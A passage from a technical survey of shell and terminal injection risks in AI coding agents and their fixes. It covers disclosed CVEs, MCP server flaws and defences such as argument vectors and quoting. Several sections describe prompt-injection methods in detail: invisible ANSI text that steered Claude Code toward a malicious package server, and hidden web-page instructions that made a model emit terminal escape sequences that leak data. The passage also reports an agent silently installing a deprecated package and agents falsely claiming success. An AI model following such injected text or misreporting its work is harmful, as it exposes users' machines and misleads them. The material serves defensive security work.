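Training the model to ignore hidden instructions wouldn't help, because the model hasn't obeyed anything in the issue title. But the attack works only if the model makes a quoting mistake, and the direct results in QuoteBench show that current models seldom do when a command involves one shell. The attack is more likely to succeed if the model has to pass the title through `ssh` or `docker exec`, or if the attacker can open many issues and wait for one mistake.

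Patched examples of this route are hard to find, probably because there is usually nothing to patch. Vulnerability databases list faults in particular versions of a product, whereas a model that fails to quote a title correctly in a shell command may quote it correctly on the next attempt. In the Kiro editor flaw described below, the attacker chooses a folder name, but ordinary code built the command rather than the model, so it is not an example of this route.

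### OpenCode and the address of a sign-in page

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in 2024, is a common interface between agents and outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. Some remote servers ask the user to sign in through OAuth, a standard that sends the user to a login page. The server supplies the address of that page.

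In OpenCode, a coding agent from the company Anomaly, a malicious server could use the address to run a command on the developer's machine. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes the path:

1. A developer adds a remote MCP server to OpenCode and starts the sign-in.
2. The server sends the address of its sign-in page.
3. OpenCode passes the address to `open`, a widely used package that opens addresses in a browser.
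4. On Windows, or in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, `open` puts the address into a PowerShell command without escaping it.
5. PowerShell treats part of the address as a command and runs it with the developer's permissions.

None of these steps involves the language model. On macOS and Linux, OpenCode opens the browser without a shell, so the flaw doesn't exist there.

Programmers usually defend against malicious addresses by accepting only those that start with `http` or `https`. Poireault (2026) explains in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that this check isn't enough here, because an attacker can hide a command in an apparently legitimate HTTPS address. The check establishes which protocol the browser will use, which doesn't affect how PowerShell parses the address.

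OpenCode 1.18.33, which Anomaly released on September 28, 2026, added the check anyway, but it fixed the flaw by moving to a newer version of `open` that quotes the address correctly. Someone had reported the danger to the developers of `open` in 2023. They fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode had stayed on an older version.

The same mistake had also appeared earlier in another MCP program. In 2025, the security company JFrog found that mcp-remote, a tool that connects agents to remote servers, could run operating-system commands when it connected to an untrusted server (CVE-2025-6514). According to The Hacker News, that attack also came through the sign-in address. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains why the pattern recurs. A desktop or command-line program has to start a browser to complete an OAuth sign-in. Standard libraries have generally safe functions for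 this, but developers may use a third-party package instead.

Pillar Security, which found the OpenCode flaw, and Anomaly disagree about how serious it is. Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers are outside its threat model. It did not request a CVE number or publish an advisory, and it described the code change as a refactoring of how OpenCode launches browsers.

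Anomaly is right that a developer who adds a server has already decided to trust it to some extent. But trusting a server's answers is different from letting it run programs on one's computer. A server can also be safe when the developer adds it and later come under someone else's control. Pillar's score seems a little high for a flaw that requires the developer to start a sign-in. JFrog's score of 9.6 for mcp-remote takes the need for user interaction into account.

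Vulnerability scanners look for CVE numbers, so whichever side is right, Anomaly's silence means they won't flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32.

### Folder names in Kiro

Kiro, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a code editor with a built-in agent. AWS's January 9 bulletin, *CVE-2026-0830* (2026), warns that specially crafted folder names in a malicious workspace could lead to command injection when a user opened the workspace. The flaw was in a helper for merge requests, which are proposed code changes on the hosting service GitLab. AWS fixed it in Kiro 0.6.18.

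Pignati, in *The Kiro Agentic IDE Vulnerability (CVE-2026-0830)*, describes the code. The helper had to run Git in the right folder, so it built a string of this form and gave it to a shell:

```
cd FOLDER; GIT-COMMAND
```

The tool didn't put quotes around the folder's path, so a semicolon in the path ended the `cd` command and the shell read whatever followed as a new command. According to Pignati, this happened when the developer asked the agent for something like a summary of the open merge requests. The request was harmless and the agent chose a suitable tool for it, but the tool assembled the command badly.

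Pignati reports that AWS removed `cd` from the command string. The repaired helper starts Git without a shell and passes the folder to the operating system as a separate setting. AWS's bulletin confirms the crafted folder names and the fixed version but doesn't describe the code, so these details rely on Pignati's account.

### Three disputed flaws in Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The company Phoenix Security ran static analysis on it, which means examining a program's code without running it. In Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*, the company describes how it reduced more than 100 findings to eight hypotheses and ended up with three vulnerabilities:

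| Vulnerability | What an outsider has to control | What Claude Code did with it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35020 | the environment variable `TERMINAL` | inserted it into a shell command that looks for a program |
| CVE-2026-35021 | the name of a file opened in an editor | put it between double quotes in a shell command |
| CVE-2026-35022 | a setting for a login helper | ran the entire setting as a shell command |

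The file-name flaw is the same double-quoting mistake as in `cat "$(date).txt"`. An attacker can exploit it only if the developer opens the malicious file through Claude Code's editor feature.

Anthropic closed the report about `TERMINAL` as "Informative", arguing that anyone who controls an environment variable can already execute code. Phoenix replied with eight ways to set the variable, including editor workspace settings, CI variables and Linux service definitions. Some of these support Anthropic's argument, since someone who can edit a service definition, for example, can already make it run a different program. Editor settings in a downloaded repository are a better counterexample, provided the editor applies them before the user agrees to trust the repository.

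Anthropic also closed the report about the login helper, calling the behaviour "working as designed". The setting contains a command that fetches the user's credentials, so Claude Code is supposed to run it. Phoenix attributes the flaw to missing escaping and recommends starting the helper without a shell. That would not stop an attacker who can write the setting, because they could name their own script without using any metacharacters. This is the other mistake in MITRE's entry on command injection, in which outside input chooses the whole command.

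The more important question is whether Claude Code should accept such a setting from a repository that nobody has approved. Normally it first asks the user to trust the workspace. In non-interactive mode it doesn't ask, and Anthropic says that whoever automates it is responsible for deciding whether to trust the workspace. Phoenix describes a CI job that uses this mode to review a stranger's proposed change. If the change includes a new settings file, the helper specified in that file runs with access to the CI machine's credentials. Not everyone who writes CI jobs will know that they have this responsibility.

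Both sides compare the helper with the one in Git, which also runs a configured command to get passwords. Phoenix cites seven vulnerabilities in Git's credential tools since 2020, but the ones it lists involve problems such as malformed addresses and stray line breaks in the text Git passes to a helper. They don't show that running a configured helper is itself a flaw.

Phoenix's tests are strongest for the login helper. On April 3, 2026, it ran Claude Code 2.1.91, then the latest version, and recorded a web request that the helper had sent. For the other two flaws, it reports that four of six test inputs worked on the first and both test inputs worked on the second.

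All three flaws are outside the part of Claude Code that handles the model's commands, so the permission checks and sandbox for those commands don't cover the flaws.

### Values that programs read as options

Correct quoting doesn't prevent argument injection. In `date '-u'`, Bash removes the quotes before it starts `date`, so `date` receives `-u` and prints the time in UTC.

Argument injection can also defeat a rule that allows only certain programs. An agent's configuration usually lists the program and arguments that start each local MCP server. *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw* (2026) summarises research by the company OX Security, which found tools that restricted the program but not what attackers could do with the arguments. Many ordinary programs have options that load or run other code, so an attacker who controls an allowed program's arguments may be able to run any code.

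The closest case with a published fix is CVE-2026-41613 in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. A link on a web page can open a dialog that offers to install an MCP server. According to Oasis Security's *Envade* (2026), the dialog showed five fields and silently saved five more, including environment variables. Node.js, which runs many MCP servers, reads extra options from one such variable, and an attacker could use those options to make Node.js load malicious code. A user who approved the apparently ordinary server would run the attacker's code the next time the server started. Oasis Security advises updating to version 1.119.1 or later.

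The fault was in the dialog, which didn't show the user everything they were approving. This differs slightly from the textbook form of argument injection, because no program parsed data as an option by mistake. Node.js correctly treated the variable as a list of options.

A tool's inputs can also allow more than its purpose requires. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a flaw in an old MCP server for controlling a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start any other program in place of the browser. The harness treats the call as covered by the user's approval of web browsing.

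The maintainers archived the server in May 2025, so the flaw will not be fixed. Agents still install discontinued MCP servers like this one. Glow Labs, which found the flaw, studied sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a discontinued MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from its training data. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

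### Tracing model output to dangerous calls

Researchers have looked for these flaws more systematically by following data through the code of agents and their tools. They call a flaw "taint-style" if untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as starting a shell, without an adequate check.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected known vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database in February 2026 and reviewed 35 relevant entries, then found another 18 flaws in the issues of 100 popular projects. The resulting 53 vulnerabilities affected 45 servers:

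| Type of vulnerability | Number |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 9 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 |
| DNS rebinding, a way to reach a local server from a web page | 4 |
| Requests to addresses the server should not contact | 3 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL injection | 2 |

Command injection accounts for just over half. Its share of all flaws in MCP servers may be lower, because command injection is a well-known mistake and bug hunters may look for it first.

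Forty of the 53 flaws took effect when the model called a tool and filled in its parameters. The rest took effect earlier, when the server registered its tools with the agent. In a typical command injection of the first kind, the model sends a value in the right field, and the server pastes it into a shell string. The model sees only the tool's description, not the server's code. Just 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues examined included any security guidance.

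The average repair of these flaws changed 204 lines in three or four files, and the maintainers needed 37 days on average. Of 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues examined, four left the flaw exploitable.

They also wrote 792 malicious prompts based on the known vulnerabilities and gave them to GPT-4o to test how easily an attacker could get a model to trigger such flaws. Without any defence, 56.6% of the attempts succeeded. When they added warnings to the tool descriptions and made the model reconsider each call, the success rate fell to 0.04%.

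GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the first figure is weak evidence about current models. The second may overstate how well the defence works, since every prompt was malicious and a model that refused all calls would have scored even better. Oddly, a warning about the wrong type of vulnerability worked better than a correct but general one. Before the reconsideration step, attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time with the wrong warning and 21.6% with the general one. Perhaps a specific warning makes the model more cautious whether or not it's accurate.

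Other researchers have built tools that search for new flaws. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes two. AgentFuzz runs an application and searches for prompts that trigger a vulnerability, and TaintP2X examines the code and traces model-generated values to sensitive operations. Shi and colleagues cite AgentFuzz and a third project, LLMSmith, as evidence that a model's output can trigger vulnerable code in agent frameworks and applications. *AGENT AUDIT*, the scanner from the first section, also searches for new flaws.

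A dangerous call in the code does not by itself show that an attacker can influence the command it runs. Cui describes three tools that all execute a command. The first uses text from the agent, the second replaces that text with a fixed value before running the command, and the third checks the text against a list of permitted commands. A scanner that looks only for the call would report all three, although only the first clearly lets an attacker influence the command.

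Cui built a tool that records this context and ran it on 67 public repositories of agent software:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Sensitive operations found | 23,866 |
| Operations that outside input might influence | 9,821 |
| Operations with a visible safeguard | 3,075 |

Sensitive operations here include shell commands, file access and network access. Cui then tried to reproduce 22 behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another awaited disclosure, and safeguards blocked the remaining 20.

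The 22 behaviours came from a pilot group of 13 repositories, and the work has not yet gone through peer review, so it doesn't establish that only one in 20 suspicious calls is exploitable. But together with Phoenix's reduction of more than 100 findings to three, the result is a good reason to distrust headlines based on raw scanner counts.

### Attacks that need no quoting mistake

People call some attacks on agents command injection even though the shell parses every command as its writer intended. Plugin4Shell, for example, is despite its name a problem in how agents download plugins, the add-ons that give them new tools and instructions.

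A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact version of the code, so that the plugin can't change after review. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains how the company AIR got around this. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name looks like a commit hash. When the agent requests the pinned version, Git returns the branch instead, and the agent doesn't check which one it received. Quoting wouldn't prevent this, because Git receives the correct text but interprets it as a branch name.

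The trick worked against Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and AIR reached the same result in Gemini CLI by another mechanism. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the malicious version could arrive without any user action. The attack requires a host that allows such branch names, such as Bitbucket or a self-hosted Git server. GitHub refuses them.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. At the time of the article, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had discontinued Gemini CLI and was directing its users to a newer agent.

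Pinning can fail without an attacker too. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that the company Corelight had fixed an MCP server to one release, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages it needs). The launcher fetched new versions of these packages whenever it rebuilt the installation. If an attacker had published a malicious version of one, the launcher could have installed it and run it with the agent user's access.

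### Exploitation outside tests

Almost everything known about these flaws comes from researchers who attacked their own machines or test repositories. The CVE record for Kiro, MITRE's *Command Injection in Kiro GitLab Merge Request Helper* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". CISA added the assessment on the day AWS published its bulletin, so it doesn't cover any later exploitation.

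PointGuard AI writes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the GitHub issue flaws when Novee disclosed them, which doesn't rule out smaller attacks. Nobody has reported an attack through the abandoned browser server. The published accounts of the OpenCode flaw don't describe any victims either, but the flaw had no CVE number, so few companies would have known to check whether they had been attacked.

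In at least one reported attack, a GitHub issue led to real damage. Phoenix Security, citing the security company Snyk, describes an incident known as Clinejection, in which an attacker used prompt injection in an issue to take over the workflow that sorted issues for Cline, a coding agent. The attacker then tampered with files that GitHub Actions had stored for reuse, and published a malicious package. Phoenix says the attack affected more than five million users, but that may be the number of people who use Cline, not the number who installed the package.

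Attackers have also targeted agents through package registries. In June 2026, a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, hit packages with MCP-related names on PyPI, the main Python registry. According to Help Net Security, it searched for the keys of AI coding assistants.

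## Control characters sent to and from the terminal

A terminal acts on control characters, such as the one Ctrl-C produces or the escape character that starts a colour change, but treats quotes, dollar signs and backslashes as ordinary text. It is therefore another interpreter between an agent and the machine, and shell quoting has no effect on it. If an agent prints a correctly quoted control sequence with `printf`, the terminal still carries it out.

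Most terminals today are programs that rely on a pseudo-terminal, an operating-system interface that lets a process communicate as if it were attached to a conventional terminal (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026). A harness can also create a pseudo-terminal. Harnesses that type into an open terminal often use tmux, sending keystrokes with `send-keys` and reading the screen with `capture-pane`.

### Keys as characters

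Terminus 2, the agent that comes with Terminal-Bench, works this way. Its model writes the keys to press in JSON:

```
{"keystrokes": "date\n"}
```

When the model writes `date\n` in a JSON string, the decoder turns `\n` into a newline, which acts like pressing Enter, so the shell runs `date`. If the model writes `\\n` by mistake, the terminal receives a backslash and the letter *n*, and the text stays at the prompt without running. When the agent then types `echo ok` and a proper newline, Bash reads `date\necho ok`, removes the backslash and looks for a program called `datenecho`.

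Other keys have their own characters:

| Key | In JSON | In Bash's `$'...'` | tmux's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | `\r` | `\r` | `Enter` |
| Ctrl-C | `\u0003` | `\x03` | `C-c` |
| Ctrl-D | `\u0004` | `\x04` | `C-d` |
| Escape | `\u001b` | `\x1b` | `Escape` |

JSON doesn't allow raw control characters or the `\x1b` escape inside a string, so a model that copies the Bash form produces an invalid tool call. The tmux names work only if the harness passes them to tmux as names. If it sends `C-c` as literal text, the terminal receives those three characters and the running program isn't interrupted.

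The terminal turns Ctrl-C into an interrupt signal for the program in the foreground, but a pipe between two processes passes the character on as data. In a small test in *Nexus* (2026), Ctrl-C stopped a waiting program in both attempts through a pseudo-terminal and in neither of the two through a pipe.

The Escape key causes a different problem because it sends the same character that begins a control sequence. According to *Terminal Lucidity* (2025), many applications wait briefly after an escape character to see whether more follows. If an agent sends Escape and a letter in one burst, a program may read them as a single Alt-key combination, so a harness should pause between the two.

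tmux also has a syntax of its own. The software in *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026), which runs several agents in tmux, avoids `send-keys` because tmux can interpret characters such as `#` and `;` in the text. It pastes the text from a tmux buffer instead, checks that the text has appeared on the screen, and only then sends Enter.

### Keystrokes that arrive too early

A harness that types commands into a terminal gets no automatic signal when one finishes. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes how Terminus 2 sends a series of commands without waiting for each one, then captures the screen once at the end. The harness can run a separate command outside tmux and get its exit status, but it can't get the exit status of a command it typed earlier.

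If a program unexpectedly prompts for input, it reads whatever the agent types next as the answer. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a database migration script prompts for confirmation before it rebuilds the database. The agent had already queued a `cd` command. Terminus 2 typed it into the script, which accepted it as an answer and rebuilt the database.

Yang and colleagues then added software that holds a keystroke back until the agent has seen the question. On 25 tasks with such a question, Terminus 2 completed 17 without the software and all 25 with it. They used an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Newer ones might do better on some tasks, but no model can take account of a question that appears after it has chosen its keystrokes.

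### Stuck at an unfinished quote or heredoc

When an unclosed quote leaves an interactive shell waiting, Bash changes its prompt to `>`, which an agent can easily overlook. In the following session, the agent forgot to escape the apostrophe in *it's*:

```
$ echo 'it's today'
> echo '$(date)'
> '
```

Bash treats the second line as a continuation of the first. The agent quoted `$(date)` correctly, but the apostrophe before it now closes the quote left open on the first line. This swaps the quoted and unquoted text, so Bash runs `date` once the third line completes the command. An unclosed quote in one command can therefore make Bash execute text that was correctly quoted in a later one.

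An unfinished heredoc keeps the shell waiting for the closing delimiter, and every command typed in the meantime becomes part of the text. In *Chat sucked in heredoc&gt;*, a user of the Cursor editor reported that the agent's terminal was stuck at the `heredoc>` prompt, where the agent had typed a command to create a file. A Cursor staff member explained that quotes or special characters can leave the shell waiting for input, and asked whether Ctrl-C cancelled the command.

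*Terminal-World* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that recognised it was stuck in a heredoc but did not escape. It typed `EOF`, then tried Ctrl-C, and kept repeating the same attempts until it ran out of time.

Typing `EOF` closes a heredoc only if the agent chose that word as the delimiter, and it does not close an open quote. If the word matches, the shell runs the command with all the stray lines in it. Ctrl-C is the better first choice because it normally discards the unfinished command. The harness should then check for an ordinary prompt before typing anything else, and open a new terminal if none appears.

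In 89,047 public records of agents at work, Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls waiting for input. A program was waiting in 1,064 of them, and the shell itself was waiting in the other 281. Unfinished quotes and heredocs probably account for many of those 281, though a script can also make the shell wait on purpose.

### Bracketed paste

When a user pastes several lines into a terminal, an older shell runs each line as soon as it reaches the newline. Bracketed paste prevents this. The shell signals to the terminal that it supports the feature, and the terminal then puts one control sequence before the pasted text and another after it. The shell's line editor inserts everything between them, including the newlines, and runs nothing until the user presses Enter. Recent versions of Bash enable this by default.

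A harness can use the same feature to enter a multi-line command in one piece, but it has to send Enter separately. tmux adds the two markers only if its paste command includes the `-p` option and the program in the terminal supports them. Without the markers, each newline submits a line.

Bracketed paste only delays the shell's parsing of the text. After Enter, the shell runs an unescaped `$(date)` as usual. The harness also has to remove any escape characters from the text before pasting it, because a closing marker inside the text would end the paste early.

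### Output that differs from the screen

Programs send control sequences to the terminal in the same stream as their text. Most sequences go back to the VT terminals of the computer maker DEC, and people call the standardised ones ANSI escape codes. Even a single control character can change what a reader sees:

```
printf 'run date\rrun echo\n'
```

The carriage return, `\r`, moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so the text after it overwrites the text before it. A person at the terminal sees `run echo`, but a harness that reads the output through a pipe gets both parts and passes them to the model.

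In Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), the security company used this difference to hide prompt injections from the user of an agent. It tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code and found that it did not filter escape sequences in the descriptions or the output of MCP tools. The post describes four techniques:

| Technique | What the user sees | What the model receives |
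|---|---|---|
| White text on a white background | an apparent gap | the hidden text as well |
| Moving the cursor up and writing over earlier text | only the later text | both texts |
| Clearing the screen | only what follows | everything |
| A link whose label shows a different address | the label | the label and the real address |

In the white-text test, a tool returned a harmless description of the user's computers that also contained one invisible sentence claiming that Python downloads had to come from a particular server. When the user later asked for help, the model recommended that server. An attacker who controlled the server could have supplied malicious packages.

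The white text would be plainly visible on a dark background, but overwriting and clearing work with any colour scheme. The post doesn't record a response from Anthropic, and Claude Code has since gone through many versions, so the test is weak evidence about the current one.

The difference between what the user sees and what the model sees also depends on the harness. If an agent reads its terminal with `capture-pane`, it gets the text left on the screen, so the model doesn't see overwritten text either. The model still sees text hidden by colour, because `capture-pane` returns characters without their colours by default.

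### False approval prompts and hijacked terminals

Misleading output is most dangerous in an approval prompt, where the user decides whether to allow an action. In versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, control sequences in a malicious tool's title could change the text displayed in the approval prompt and the permission log, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-35651 Detail* (2026). The user could then approve one action while reading about another, and anyone who investigated later would read a misleading record in the log.

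OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.3.25. GCVE's *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7* (2026) explains that they cleaned the titles at the source and extended an existing filter to cover a whole class of control sequences. The old filter had evidently missed some. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 &lt; 2026.3.25* rates the severity at 5.3 out of 10. That score reflects only a small effect on the integrity of the displayed information. It leaves out the action that a deceived user might approve, which could do far more damage.

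Control sequences can also come from the model. *Terminal DiLLMa*, an Embrace The Red blog post that builds on a discovery by Leon Derczynski, shows that models can produce the escape character. The author wrote a small command-line program that sent a file or web page to GPT-4o and printed the reply. Instructions hidden in a web page made the model reply with sequences that changed colours, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and sounded a beep.

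Other sequences had effects outside the window. Some terminals let a reply write to the user's clipboard. Most of those tested removed the final newline, but others kept it, so pasting the text could run a command. A sequence could also make the Terminal app on macOS look up an internet address containing data from the conversation, which leaked the data without a click. The terminal in Visual Studio Code displayed links that could leak data in the same way, but asked the user before opening one.

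*Terminal DiLLMa* used a demonstration program rather than a commercial agent, so it doesn't show how many products are vulnerable. Developers can test their own with garak, an open-source scanner for language models. It includes tests for whether a model can be made to produce escape codes, either as raw characters or in written form such as `\x1b`. The written form is harmless until another program, such as `printf`, decodes it.

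*Trust No AI* (2024) observed that vendors had mostly responded to untrustworthy model output in general with a notice that AI makes mistakes. Such a notice doesn't help against text that the user can't see. Bright Security's *Detecting ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in MCP Servers with DAST*, a vendor's page about a scanner, also warns that an attacker can store control sequences in an application's data, and that MCP tools may later return them to other users.

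### Making control characters visible

The most direct defence is to encode control characters before they reach the terminal. Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character with a placeholder, which disables sequences that begin with it. This rule doesn't cover backspaces or the carriage return in the `printf` example. A safer rule keeps newlines and tabs and encodes every other control character. The Unix command `cat -v` does this, and shows the output of the `printf` example as `run date^Mrun echo`.

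Replacing control characters with visible text is usually better than deleting them, because the user can see that something tried to control the terminal. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server. It can replace the escape character with the letters `ESC`, and always does so when the user reviews a server's configuration. It handles only MCP traffic, so the harness still has to encode control characters in the output of ordinary shell commands.

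Encoding every control character also removes legitimate colours. If a harness preserves those colours by letting colour codes through, it also lets through white-on-white text. It can avoid this by encoding the text first and then adding its own colours.

The harness needs to encode control characters in both the model's input and its output. *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that models can read these characters and repeat them, which makes attacks more reliable. Encoding the input removes the raw sequences the model could copy, but the model may still produce one unprompted.

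A command sent to the shell rarely needs any control character except a newline or tab, so a harness can reject the others. An agent that has to press keys can send them in a separate field. An approval prompt should show the exact string that the harness will send, after JSON decoding and with any wrapper the harness adds. Bash's `printf %q` can make the control characters in that string visible, for example as `$'run date\rrun echo'`. The user then knows which characters the first shell will receive, but still has to work out what any nested shell will do with them, as the `rmdir` deletions showed.

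### Separate processes and their limits

A harness can avoid most problems with keystrokes by starting each command as a separate process without a terminal. An unclosed quote then can't affect the next command. An unfinished heredoc ends where the input ends, but Bash still runs the command with the text it has and only prints a warning.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in records from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. They counted commands that had timed out, been stopped or were still running when the harness looked:

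| How the harness sends commands | Calls that had not returned | Task attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| tmux or a similar program | 6.0% | 56.1% |
| pseudo-terminal | 6.6% | 40.2% |
| shell session that stays open | 2.3% | 21.8% |
| pipes | 0.7% | 8.5% |

The gap overstates the harm done by terminals, because the submissions used different models and a harness that checks the screen after a short delay also counts builds that are slow but working normally. Still, more than half of the attempts through tmux or a similar program included at least one such call, and the agent then had to decide whether to wait, answer or interrupt.

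When a harness runs a command in a separate process, it usually closes the process's input, so a program that asks a question receives an end-of-file signal instead of an answer. Yang and colleagues tested this with 156 commands that ask questions. Eighteen (11.5%) returned status zero without performing the requested action; `docker system prune`, for example, deleted nothing. Another 12 went ahead without confirmation, including `ssh-keygen`, which created a key with an empty passphrase. When the same kinds of command ran in a terminal where nobody typed, 123 of 125 hung, a failure that is easier to notice.

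If a program has an option that answers its questions in advance, the agent can use that option and then check the result. For programs without one, Yang and colleagues keep the input open and use information from the operating system to tell the agent what the program is waiting for. Their software detected 85.0% of the waits in a test on 120 Linux commands and raised no false alarms on 119 others. In 225 runs with five models, false claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9.

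Some programs, such as full-screen editors and debuggers, need a terminal. A harness can open one for them and close it afterwards, so leftover keystrokes don't reach the shell that runs the agent's other commands.

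## Passing data without another layer of parsing

Running each command in its own process stops one command's quotes from affecting the next, but a shell still parses each command. Developers can often avoid that parsing, and where they can't, ordinary code rather than the model can do the escaping.

Take a file called `it's $(date).txt`, whose name contains an apostrophe, a space and a command substitution. A Python program has the name in the variable `name` and tries to print the file:

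```
subprocess.run(f'cat "{name}"', shell=True)
```

The shell receives `cat "it's $(date).txt"` and runs `date`, so `cat` looks for a file that doesn't exist. Single quotes in the template would also fail because the name contains an apostrophe.

### Argument vectors

The developers of Pyre, a code checker for Python, recommend not starting another program if the language can do the job itself. Here `open(name).read()` is enough. If the job does need another program, they recommend starting it without a shell:

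```
subprocess.run(["cat", "--", name])
```

`cat` now receives the name unchanged. According to the Python documentation, Python's functions for starting programs never use a shell unless the caller requests one, so the argument list can safely contain any shell metacharacter.

Windows is a partial exception because a Windows program receives a single command line, so Python joins the argument list into a string and the new program splits it again. Most programs follow the same rules as Python, but Windows may run a batch file in a system shell, which parses arguments that Python hasn't escaped for it. For batch files with untrusted arguments, the Python documentation suggests `shell=True`, the opposite of the usual advice, because Python then escapes the special characters. This matters to coding agents because `npm`, the package manager for Node.js, starts through a batch file on Windows.

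An argument vector also doesn't help if the program in it is a shell and the name is part of the shell's code. If the job needs a shell, the code can be a fixed string and the name a separate argument:

```
subprocess.run(["bash", "-c", 'cat -- "$1"', "show", name])
```

Bash parses only `cat -- "$1"`. It stores the word `show` as the script's name and the file name as `$1`, and it doesn't scan the value of `$1` for substitutions. Python code after `python3 -c` can receive data the same way, through `sys.argv`.

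Some programs pass their arguments to a shell even when the caller runs them without one. `watch`, which repeats a command every two seconds, normally joins its arguments and passes them to `sh -c`. The list `["watch", "cat", "$(date).txt"]` therefore runs `date` on each repeat unless the caller adds `-x`. A developer can't tell from the list alone whether a program will do this, so they have to know how each program handles its arguments.

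### Names that begin with a dash

The `--` in these examples prevents argument injection. If the file were called `-n`, `["cat", name]` would make `cat` number the lines of its standard input. With `--` before the name, `cat` opens the file.

The `--` convention doesn't always work. `cat` treats a lone `-` as standard input even after `--`, and Bash's `echo` prints `--` instead of treating it as the end of options. Writing `./` before the name of a file in the current directory works with any program, because the argument no longer starts with a dash.

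Values that aren't paths need another check. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* presents this list as the correct way to test whether a server responds:

```
args = ['ping', '-c', '1', myserver]
```

If a program passes `myserver` directly to `ping` as an argument, without a shell, a semicolon in the value can't start a second command. But if the value is `-V`, the usual Linux version of `ping` prints its version number instead of contacting a server. The program should put `--` before the value or check that it looks like a host name. Neither measure helps if an attacker can choose the options passed to `ping`.

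### Quoting functions

Sometimes a string is unavoidable, as with `ssh`. The code that builds the string should then quote each value at the point where it inserts it. Python's function for this is `shlex.quote`:

```
subprocess.run("cat -- " + shlex.quote(name), shell=True)
```

The shell receives `cat -- 'it'"'"'s $(date).txt'`. The function put the name in single quotes and replaced the apostrophe with `'"'"'`, which is equivalent to `'\''`. Bash's `printf %q` turns the same name into `it\'s\ \$\(date\).txt`. Bash reads both quoted forms as the original name.

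The template must not add quotes of its own. If a developer writes `'` on both sides of the function's output, the name `$(date).txt` becomes `''$(date).txt''`. The added quotes pair up with the function's quotes and leave the name unquoted, so the shell runs `date`.

A value needs quoting once for each shell that will parse it:

```
command = "cat -- " + shlex.quote(name)
subprocess.run(["ssh", "host", command])
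```

Python starts `ssh` from an argument list, so only the server's shell parses `command`. In an example on the Python documentation's *shlex* page, a local shell also parses the line, so the code calls `shlex.quote` again on the whole remote command. The page also warns that `shlex.quote` is only for Unix shells and that its output could allow command injection in other shells. For example, `cmd.exe` treats single quotes as ordinary characters, so an `&` between them still separates commands.

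Quoting also can't make text safe to type into a terminal. RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust, describes this limit in a Rust package also called `shlex`. Its quoting functions leave control characters in the text. A shell that reads a script or a `-c` string treats them as data, but in an interactive shell they can lead to command injection. RustSec calls the problem "essentially unfixable". docs.rs' *Module shlex::quoting_warning* extends the warning to some terminals connected to a non-interactive program. The warning applies to harnesses that type commands through tmux.

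Bash's `printf %q` avoids the problem by writing control characters as escape sequences inside `$'...'`, but the receiving shell must support that notation. *printf(1)*, the Linux manual page for the standalone `printf` program, describes similar behaviour and notes that a shell may have its own version.

### What escaping achieved in QuoteBench

Li and colleagues replayed their stored commands through the added shell again, this time quoting each command before inserting it. All 448 results, one for each of eight models on 56 tasks, matched those from the direct path. The 292 commands that had broken in the added shell without quoting worked again, and another 33 that had been wrong from the start still failed.

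A correct escaping function should produce exactly this result, and Li and colleagues call the repair trivial. It is more informative to compare it with the other remedy they tested, which was to tell the model about the extra shell. The figures are tasks solved out of 56:

| Model | Extra shell, no remedy | Model told about the shell | Software escapes the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 17 | 51 | 53 |
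| Opus-4.8 | 15 | 32 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11 | 8 | 44 |

The two remedies work almost equally well for GPT-5.6-sol. The weakest models gain nothing from the warning, but they write decent commands for one shell, and the software can handle the second shell.

A harness shouldn't both warn the model about an extra shell and handle that shell in software. A model that adapts to the warning would escape its command for a shell the software already handles. Many such commands would fail, as they did when the prompt described an extra shell that wasn't there.

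### Environment variables and standard input

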